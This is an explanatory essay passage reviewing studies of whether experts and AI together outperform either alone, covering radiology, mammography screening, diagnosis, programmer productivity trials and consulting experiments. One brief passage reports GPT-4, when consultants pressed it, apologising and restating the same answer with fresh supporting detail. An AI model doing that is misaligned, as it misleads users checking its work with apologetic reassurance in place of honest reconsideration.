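Supporters of augmentation can concede most of this. Few jobs, and perhaps no whole companies, are purely augmented or purely automated. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* treats a job as a bundle of tasks, and a nurse's bundle contains some tasks that AI leaves unchanged, some that it augments, some that it automates and some that are new. Whether AI augments or automates a nurse's work therefore depends on the task.

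Defenders of the distinction reply that nobody has to classify a whole job. A designer works on one step at a time and has to decide whether the expert will form her own judgment before the machine offers an answer. That question can usually be settled, even for a product that people use in several ways. The answer can change as users grow more trusting, so someone has to keep watching what they do and can't rely on the product's label. The answer also can't be used to predict wages, because those depend on demand and on who else can do the work.

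A law firm in Anthropic's interviews shows how hard it can be to separate augmentation from automation. AI now drafts some of the firm's documents, and junior lawyers review the drafts with senior ones so that the juniors still develop judgement. The drafting is automated, but the firm could either ask each junior to write down the main arguments before opening the draft or let her open it first. The model, the document and the job would be the same either way, but she would have to work out the argument herself only if she wrote before reading.

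## Do a skilled worker and an AI together beat the better of the two?

If the law firm's AI wrote better drafts than its junior lawyers could, and their corrections made the drafts worse, clients would be better off with the uncorrected drafts. The firm can't easily score its drafts to check whether this is happening, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on tasks they can score, many of them in medicine. On average, people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Some arrangements do much better than average, usually because they don't rely on the person to decide case by case whether to believe the AI.

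### When overruling the AI helps

In the first section's example, a radiologist and an AI disagreed on 22 of 100 scans, and she was right in 6 of those disagreements. The AI alone made 10 mistakes, 4 of them on scans she also got wrong.

If she tossed a coin for each disagreement, she would get about 11 of the 22 wrong. With the 4 shared mistakes, that makes about 15, more than she would make by accepting every answer the AI gives.

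Now suppose the radiologist starts from the AI's answers and overrules some of them. Each correct override removes a mistake and each incorrect one adds a mistake:

mistakes together = 10 − correct overrides + incorrect overrides

Overruling the AI therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct. She is right in only 27% of the disagreements, so she has to pick out the ones in which she is likely to be right. If she overrules the AI 8 times and is right 5 times, the pair makes 8 mistakes, fewer than the AI alone.

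This rule counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they aren't in cancer screening. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as recalling a healthy woman, the doctor should overrule a "normal" result whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 11. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore undervalue a cautious doctor.

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, worked out when the AI alone beats the pair at any level of accuracy. The proof, in the paper's supplement, *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, treats the person's errors and the AI's as unrelated. Counting only advice that contradicts the person's own answer, the AI does better alone when

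(odds that the AI is right ÷ odds that the person is right) > (share of wrong advice the person rejects ÷ share of right advice the person rejects)

An AI that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and a radiologist who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so the left side is 2.25. Suppose she rejects 70% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice. The right side is then 2.33, and the pair comes out very slightly ahead. The same radiologist would do as follows with a weaker or a stronger AI:

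| AI alone | Radiologist alone | Together | Gain over the radiologist alone | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 82.6% | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 90% | 80% | 90.2% | 10.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 95% | 80% | 92.1% | 12.1 points | −2.9 points |

She is equally good at judging advice in every row. As the AI improves, it helps her more, but she adds less to it and eventually makes its results worse.

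### What the pooled experiments found

Real experiments show much the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that tested the people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict rather than generate text. The differences below use the scale from the first section, on which 1 equals the spread of the scores.

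| People and AI together, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose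 between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their combined result was +0.22, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

Whether the person or the AI was stronger made a large difference to the result of combining them. In one set of experiments, crowd workers got help on different tasks from an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

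Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Even if they don't, a weaker AI would make the pair look better, as the table of invented results shows. But people do seem to have judged the AI's advice more accurately for birds than for hotel reviews. If both tasks had two possible answers and the errors were unrelated, people settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly for birds and about 60% for hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI would have settled 69% of the disagreements about reviews correctly.

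Developers often hope that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation will fix this. Neither made a measurable difference to the pooled results.

The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers almost entirely different experiments, all with generative AI, and finds the same pattern. Across 54 experiments, the loss against the better of the two is 0.35, but it shrinks to 0.20 without the eight biggest outliers. So the loss persists with generative AI, though its size is uncertain.

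The update also found that, by both measures, people and AI did better when they divided the work. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. These comparisons are exploratory because the team tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents also searched for studies and extracted the data, with only small-scale checks by people.

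Both averages mix professionals with students and crowd workers, so neither is specific to experts. In the update, crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so their results are a poor guide to how a radiologist would perform with it.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each condition.

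The radiologists saw some cases with the AI's probabilities and some without. The researchers also varied whether the cases included the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. For each condition, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

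CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average and slowed them down by about 4%. The gap between their estimates and CheXpert's shrank by 18%, so they had not ignored it. The clinical history did make them more accurate, so they had useful information that CheXpert lacked.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero and got worse when the probability was intermediate.

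To find out why, the team fitted a model of how radiologists combined the two sources of evidence. In simplified form it is

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × weight of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

The weight of evidence is the logarithm described in the section on design principles. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, but their *b* was only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent, after accounting for what she has already noticed. Her estimate should rise to 50%, but with the radiologists' values of *b* and *d* it rises to about 30%.

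Radiologists who give the AI too little weight lose some of the benefit of its evidence, but their estimates still move in the right direction, so this can't by itself explain why some got worse. The team's explanation is that radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspicious and also raises the AI's estimate, she counts the shadow twice. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, although correct use of the same information would have lowered them.

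Agarwal and colleagues favour giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than having them work on it together. When the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, its help made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still and took none of their time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its estimate. This left few cases in which a radiologist using the AI was the best choice.

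The team calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI for one condition, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), assuming each radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should handle almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. If radiologists could learn to combine that estimate correctly with their own reading, it would be best for them and the AI to share far more cases.

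Radiologists might learn to use the AI better with practice. About 48% of them improved with AI, and none had months of practice with this system. CheXpert is also an old model, and a current one that could read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage. The recommended split is calculated from experimental data, and no hospital has tested it on patients.

### A trial that changed how many radiologists read each scan

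The largest success in radiology came from a trial that used AI mainly to decide how much attention each scan should get. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as in ordinary screening. In the other, an AI called Transpara, version 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, but it did not decide any case without a radiologist.

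*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in a trial of AI-supported mammography screening. That is a drop from two readings per woman to about 1.1. The results below come from that review and from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

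| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were the trial's main test, because a system that finds more cancers might still miss the dangerous ones. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with ordinary screening, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of that range is an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening passed. The result doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, because the range includes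 both decreases and increases.

The raw counts also make the gain in sensitivity harder to interpret. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers found with AI were probably ones that would otherwise have been found later or would never have harmed the woman. Detecting a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it raises the measured sensitivity.

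An expert panel took the more hopeful view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but doctors could have caught these cancers in time or found ones that would have stayed small. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

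Even so, matching the performance of two radiologists with a little over half the reading is a considerable gain over people alone. MASAI had no group screened by the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists and the AI together beat the better of the two.

Norwegian screening data suggest that the radiologists added something to what the AI could do alone. Version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening there, so about one in eight scored lower. A system that closed every lower-scoring case would have missed those cancers, whereas in MASAI one radiologist would still have read the scans. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5%, so fewer cancers would depend on a single reader.

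### Physicians with a language model

Someone reading a mammogram looks for one disease in one kind of image, but a physician diagnosing a sick patient has to work out which of many diseases to consider. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could help physicians do this. The physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

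So the physicians gained at most a little from GPT-4's help and scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. That gap is much larger than one would expect from the pooled averages, and people cite this result most often when they argue for letting AI diagnose alone.

It supports that less strongly than it seems to. Each imaginary patient came as a written case, with the examination done and the relevant facts already chosen. A physician has to examine a real patient and work out which facts matter, and may have to ask a frightened or confused patient the same question in several ways. The 92% measures how well GPT-4 reasoned from a prepared case, which is an important part of diagnosis but not all of it. The trial does show that giving physicians access to a model that reasons well isn't enough to improve their own reasoning.

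Training doctors in AI literacy could reduce overreliance, but it doesn't fully prevent it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians who had received such training still followed a language model's wrong advice.

Another remedy is to combine diagnoses from doctors and AI models by a rule, so that nobody has to decide whether to believe the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of this approach, with more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were significantly more accurate than either the doctors or the AI systems alone, because doctors and AI made systematically different mistakes that tended to cancel out.

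This result is one of the few in medicine where people and AI together clearly beat the better of the two. But it came from written cases, and groups with several people and several models did best. Although a hospital can run several models cheaply, it can rarely get several doctors to diagnose the same patient.

### Assigning cases by confidence

Dividing cases between people and AI requires fewer people than pooling everyone's answers. Fügener and colleagues found that it was consistently best for AI to handle the relatively easy judgement tasks alone, for people and AI to work together on tasks where they are about equally good, and for people to handle the relatively hard ones without AI.

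Fügener and colleagues tested this with data from an August 2019 experiment. Crowd workers sorted 100 pictures into ten classes, such as breeds of dog, either alone or with recommendations from Inception v3, an image classifier. The AI got 77 right. The researchers then simulated different ways of organising the work, using the AI's certainty about each picture to predict how hard it would be.

| Arrangement | Correct pictures out of 100 |
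|---|---|
| One person for each picture | About 68 |
| AI alone | 77 |
| One person with AI advice for each picture | About 80 |
| Work split according to the AI's certainty | About 88 |

In the split with as many people as pictures, the AI judged the 64 easiest pictures alone, and each of the next 16 was judged by one person with AI advice. A group of about four people judged each of the 20 hardest without AI. Part of the gain therefore came from having several people judge each hard picture, which they had time for because the AI had done the easy ones.

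Another group of crowd workers saw the AI's certainty along with its recommendations. They followed less of its wrong advice, but also slightly less of its right advice, and their accuracy hardly changed. The same certainty figures worked well, however, for deciding who should handle which picture.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found something similar when lay people checked whether statements were true or false. The best design let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people, who also saw its estimate. But those people did almost as well without the estimate.

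The team used one round of the experiment to predict how five designs would perform, then tested all five in another round. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, so this is stronger evidence than a calculation alone. People again gave the AI too little weight, this time because they were too sure of themselves rather than because they distrusted the AI.

Many employers can't let an AI decide anything alone, because of the law or because their customers wouldn't accept it. In the fact-checking experiment, when a person had to make every decision, showing them the AI's estimate clearly improved accuracy. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as an exact probability. So the AI's advice can be worth giving when cases can't be split between the AI and a person, even though it adds little once the AI handles the cases it is confident about.

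Splitting the work beats full automation only if people are good at the cases that are hard for the AI. Fügener and colleagues simulated a group of people who struggled with the same pictures as the AI. For them, splitting the work gained 9.1 points over having one person judge each picture, and full automation gained 9.4. Among people who did comparatively well on the AI's hard pictures, splitting gained 24.0 points and full automation only 8.3. A hospital would therefore need to measure its radiologists' accuracy on the scans where its AI has low confidence, not just their average accuracy.

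The AI's confidence also has to match its accuracy, since nobody rechecks a case it gets confidently wrong. That match can hold in development and fail with new patients. Sánchez cites an independent check in which a sepsis model already in clinical use scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from others, where 0.5 is guessing. Any plan that split cases by that model's scores would have assigned many patients wrongly. A hospital that splits cases between doctors and an AI should therefore have doctors regularly check a random sample of those the AI handles alone.

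### Why some combinations work

The results fall into a pattern when one looks at who combined the two judgements.

| Study | AI | What combined the judgements | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert (2019) | Each radiologist | No average gain | The AI alone beat 78% of unaided radiologists |
| Written medical cases | GPT-4 (2023) | Each physician | 2 points higher, possibly chance | 16 points lower |
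| Sorting pictures | Inception v3 (2019 data) | A rule based on the AI's certainty | About 20 points higher | About 11 points higher |
| MASAI | Transpara 1.7 (2021–22) | A rule based on the AI's score, then radiologists | More cancers found, 44% less reading | Not tested |

In the two disappointing medical studies, professionals saw the AI's finished answer and had to decide how much to trust it. In the successful ones, a rule set in advance determined who would look at what. Professionals may be bad at weighing advice partly because they seldom find out when they were wrong to reject it. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's suspicion of cancer may not learn of the mistake for two years, or ever.

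People can still judge well between their own answer and the AI's when they are better at the task than the AI, as the crowd workers were with birds. They also need to draw on something the AI doesn't. A radiologist who has read that the patient has had a cough for a week can correct a model that was given only the image. If she and the model rely on the same image and have learned to look for the same signs, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and no way of combining their answers can correct a mistake they both make.

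Another way to keep the judgements apart is to hide the AI's answer until the workers have formed their own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading.

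Such a design still needs two radiologists for every scan, while MASAI's needed two only for the scans with the highest scores. A screening programme short of radiologists would probably choose MASAI's design, but one that has enough and cares most about not missing cancers might prefer to use the AI as a third reader.

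## Does AI make experienced workers faster and their work better?

A company that plans to keep its programmers or consultants needs to know whether AI makes them faster and their work better, which is a simpler question than the one a screening programme faces. Researchers have studied programmers more than most other professionals, and the most careful experiment on them produced results unfavourable to AI.

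### Sixteen programmers, 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 16 programmers who help maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. On average, the programmers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

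Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether she could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, she could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

For a job that takes 100 minutes by hand, the results work out like this:

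| Time for the job | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 |
| With AI, as economists predicted | 61 |
| With AI, as machine-learning experts predicted | 62 |
| With AI, as the programmers forecast | 76 |
| With AI, as the programmers believed afterwards | 80 |
| With AI, as measured | 119 |

The true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. (The raw times differed by 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that.)

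Earlier field experiments found gains, but they used measures such as lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code or making it easier to split one change into three. METR's programmers had to describe each job before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't inflate their results this way.

The extra time also doesn't seem to have improved the code, since the changes looked similar in quality with and without AI. The projects had strict standards, and another programmer usually reviewed each change before it was added.

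### Why the AI cost them time

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and consider five likely. One is false optimism about the AI, since the programmers didn't have to use it and could have stopped if they had noticed it slowing them down. The other four are that the programmers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and much of what one needs to know about an old project is known only to its maintainers.

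The slowdown was greater on tasks where programmers rated themselves expert or could work from memory. Several thought the AI had helped a lot on unfamiliar tasks. One programmer setting up Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change) for the first time estimated that it would have taken three more hours without AI.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. In screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. Review took about 11 minutes of the 119-minute job, so even without it the job would have taken about 108 minutes, still longer than by hand. The programmers also spent time writing prompts and on failed attempts they abandoned, and all this added more time than they saved on typing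 and searching.

Unwritten knowledge is harder to measure. A line of code that looks useless may keep the software working with somebody's old files. The maintainer remembers this, but as one maintainer said, "the model doesn't know the data", and explaining it to the model also takes time.

These explanations rest on interviews and small subgroups, so they are suggestive at best. Inexperience with the tools seems a weaker explanation, since programmers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't.

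Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may also feel faster. A programmer might reasonably prefer 119 easy minutes to 100 hard ones, but the employer still pays for the extra 19 minutes.

### When programmers refused to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025. By then many programmers were using coding agents, which can work through multi-step tasks on their own. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study.

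| | Change in time with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later ranges include zero, so neither result is firm evidence of a gain. METR still believes that AI sped these programmers up, and by more than the table suggests, because the data was missing the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

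Suppose a programmer has two equally long sets of jobs, and AI cuts the time by 5% for one set and 60% for the other. If she doesn't submit the second set because she might be randomly assigned to do it by hand, METR measures a saving of 5%, although the saving on all her work is 32.5%. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back jobs for this reason. One avoided submitting any job that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

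Programmers who refused to take part at all bias the result in the same direction, because they are likely to benefit most from AI. One who did take part compared working without AI to walking across a city after being used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more programmers to refuse. Some participants left jobs unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If the unfinished jobs were the ones that would have taken longest without AI, the measured average time without AI was too short.

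This argument depends on programmers knowing where AI saves them time, and in early 2025 they badly misjudged the average saving. But a person can misjudge the average and still know which tasks gain most. The bias is probably real, but its size is unknown.

Agents also make time hard to record, because a programmer who works on one task while an agent works on another has no obvious time to report for either. METR calls its new data an unreliable signal and is redesigning the study.

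### Reported speed and reported value

Surveying workers is cheaper than paying them to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

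AI can make experienced workers much faster at a task without making their work much better. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart of her data in one hour instead of ten. But she would never have built the chart without AI, and it hardly improves her project.

AI also helps with only part of the workday. In a separate analysis of its own staff, METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings. She does 20 hours of work in 8, an overall gain of 2.5 times. The analysis used records of seven employees' work with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as an upper limit. In one small sample, nearly half of the estimated time was for work the employee would not have done without AI.

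Even the modest survey answers about value may be too high. The early trial is the only study METR knows of that compared reported and measured gains in the same people, and the reported gains were about 40 percentage points higher. The survey respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR measured a slowdown among other programmers. METR's own employees, who know that history, reported the smallest gains of any group.

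METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users may have been more willing to answer. The respondents' answers were mostly consistent, which shows that they hold a steady belief about the gain but not that the belief is correct.

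### Coding agents at work

Better models may have changed the picture since, but experiments with agents and experienced workers are rare. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, studied four engineers with 7 to 14 years' experience who program industrial robots at a small company. On two days eight weeks apart, they did half of their tasks by hand and half with an agent. (One engineer missed the second day.)

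The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent, compared with 14 of 21 by hand. Their team leader also rated the agent's solutions lower on average. On a five-point scale for how well the program worked, the agent's solutions scored 1.7 on the first day and 1.8 on the second, while those written by hand scored 2.3 on both. The agent's solutions worked as well as or better than the engineers' own only on a repetitive task, which was to write the robot's movements between every pair of positions in a set.

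Part of the trouble was how the engineers used the agent. Its first answers were often a good start, but the engineers kept asking it for changes as small as adding a comma. The agent then rewrote large parts of the program and moved away from solutions that had been nearly right. The only engineer who finished a task with it on the second day used AI almost daily.

Four people are too few to generalise from, and the team leader knew which solutions came from the agent. Because of customer confidentiality, the company also had to use GPT-OSS 120B, which it could run on its own server but which was not the best model available. The trial is better evidence of what happens when a company gives experts a middling agent and a short introduction than of what agents can do.

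Much larger studies find gains, although they did not randomly assign people to use AI. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises research by Suproteem Sarkar, who compared 24 organisations that had Cursor's agent with 8 that didn't. Programmers at the organisations with the agent merged 39% more changes into their software, and they did not later undo noticeably more of them.

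Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 programmers as they adopted successive AI tools. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once programmers added interactive agents, and by 180% once they added agents that work alone. But releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. App stores gained many new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase.

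Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps that remain, such as reviewing changes and managing a release. If writing code takes half the time of a release and AI makes it ten times as fast, the release still takes 55% as long as before, so output less than doubles.

Projects may also lose quality as they gain speed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites research in which projects that adopted agents had about 18% more automated warnings about their code and 39% higher complexity. It also cites findings that AI-assisted code needs more rework, most of which falls to experienced core developers. A junior programmer may therefore save an hour that a senior one has to spend on repairs, and a study that times only the junior would show a gain.

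In the survey described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 18% of engineers mentioned the burden of verifying the AI's output, which sometimes took more time than the AI had saved. The survey's question about hours saved did not cover time spent on AI-generated material from colleagues.

### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known gains for professionals come from consulting. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, an experiment later published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. The others had to use figures and interviews to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Within each half, some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short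 lesson in writing prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product: quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| New product: minutes taken | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business problem: score for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants with AI were faster on both tasks, but their work was better on the new product and more often wrong on the business problem. On that problem, those who had the lesson finished soonest and wrote the most coherent answers, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred theirs. They also made the most mistakes, although the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could be chance.

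Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier" because AI can do one task and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. Consultants couldn't easily tell which tasks AI could do. In *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), the lead researcher says people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

The experiment doesn't show how often consultants meet problems like the second one, since the researchers deliberately chose it. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might solve that problem easily. But current models will get other tasks wrong, and consultants will still have to find out which ones.

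In a later analysis, Randazzo and colleagues looked at how consultants with GPT-4 divided up the business problem. Most went back and forth with the model throughout, questioning and rewriting its output. A smaller group chose which steps to give it and did the rest themselves. About a quarter handed over the whole problem and changed little of what came back. They all had the same tool and the same problem, so whether GPT-4 augmented or automated their work was largely up to them. Because careful consultants may have chosen differently from hurried ones, comparing the groups' results can't show which way of working is best.

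Arguing with the model is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Who the Agent Rewards* also describes a study of more than 70 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answer to a business problem. The harder they pressed, the more it apologised and restated the same answer with new supporting detail. It would be better to check the answer against a separate source, such as a colleague or the original figures.

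### Customer support

The strongest evidence that AI spreads skill comes from a software company's help desk. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 human support agents, some of whom had an AI tool that suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents with the tool resolved about 14% more problems an hour on average. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* reports that the gain was 34% for novices and less skilled agents, while the most experienced hardly benefited. In the version of the study that the economists published in 2025, the most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

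The tool was trained on the company's past conversations, including those of its best agents. It gave newcomers advice that would otherwise have taken them months to pick up, but experts mostly got suggestions close to what they would have written anyway. Experts still had to read these suggestions, and may sometimes have been tempted to send one that was a little worse than their own reply.

A support agent can also count as experienced after a year or so, whereas the programmers in METR's trial had spent five years on a single project.

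### Do novices gain more than experts?

Several other studies had results similar to the help desk's. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers, some of whom could use an assistant that suggests the next lines of code. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. MIT Sloan gives the gain as 27% to 39% for junior developers and recent hires, and 8% to 13% for senior ones.

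Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) seems to show the opposite for agents. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A session counts as a verified success if there is hard evidence that it worked, such as code passing its tests.

| Study | Novices or weaker workers | Experts or stronger workers | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 34% gain | Hardly any gain | Problems resolved per hour, compared with no AI |
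| Code suggestions | 27–39% gain | 8–13% gain | Tasks completed, compared with no AI |
| Consultants, new product | 43% gain | 17% gain | Scores, compared with their own earlier scores |
| Claude Code | 15% of sessions succeed | 28–33% of sessions succeed | Success with AI only |

(In the last row, the second figure covers everyone from intermediate level upwards.)

*Who the Agent Rewards* interprets the last row as showing that tools which suggest answers narrow the gap between novices and experts, while agents widen it. This may be true, but the figures can't establish it because they don't compare people working with and without AI. If novices would succeed 2% of the time by hand and experts 25%, Claude Code would have raised novices' success rate by 13 percentage points and experts' by at most 8, even though experts still succeed twice as often when using it. Claude also judged each person's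 expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

Sarkar found that experienced programmers were more likely than less experienced ones to accept an agent's code, the reverse of the pattern with autocomplete. This also doesn't settle whether AI makes experienced workers faster or their work better, because they could accept more code without gaining more from it.

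The consultants' figures exaggerate the gap in the other direction. Someone who scores below average on one task has often had bad luck and tends to do better on the next, even without AI. The people in the lower half were also trained consultants at an elite firm, not novices.

The evidence that novices gain more is good for tools that suggest text or code, but *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the studies behind it all tested such tools, so they can't settle the question for agents. Familiarity with the task may also matter more than seniority, since even a senior engineer is a beginner in a new programming language. METR's programmers were all experts, but AI slowed them less on the jobs they knew less well. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, engineers were about equally likely to name speed on their usual tasks (31%) and work in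 unfamiliar code or technologies (30%) as an agent's main value.

### Three reasons why experts may gain less

Experts may have less room to improve. If a tool's advice is as good as the work of someone who resolves three problems an hour, it can help a person who resolves two, but not one who already resolves three. This fits the help desk results well, but it can't explain why METR's programmers got slower, because a lack of room to improve wouldn't slow them down.

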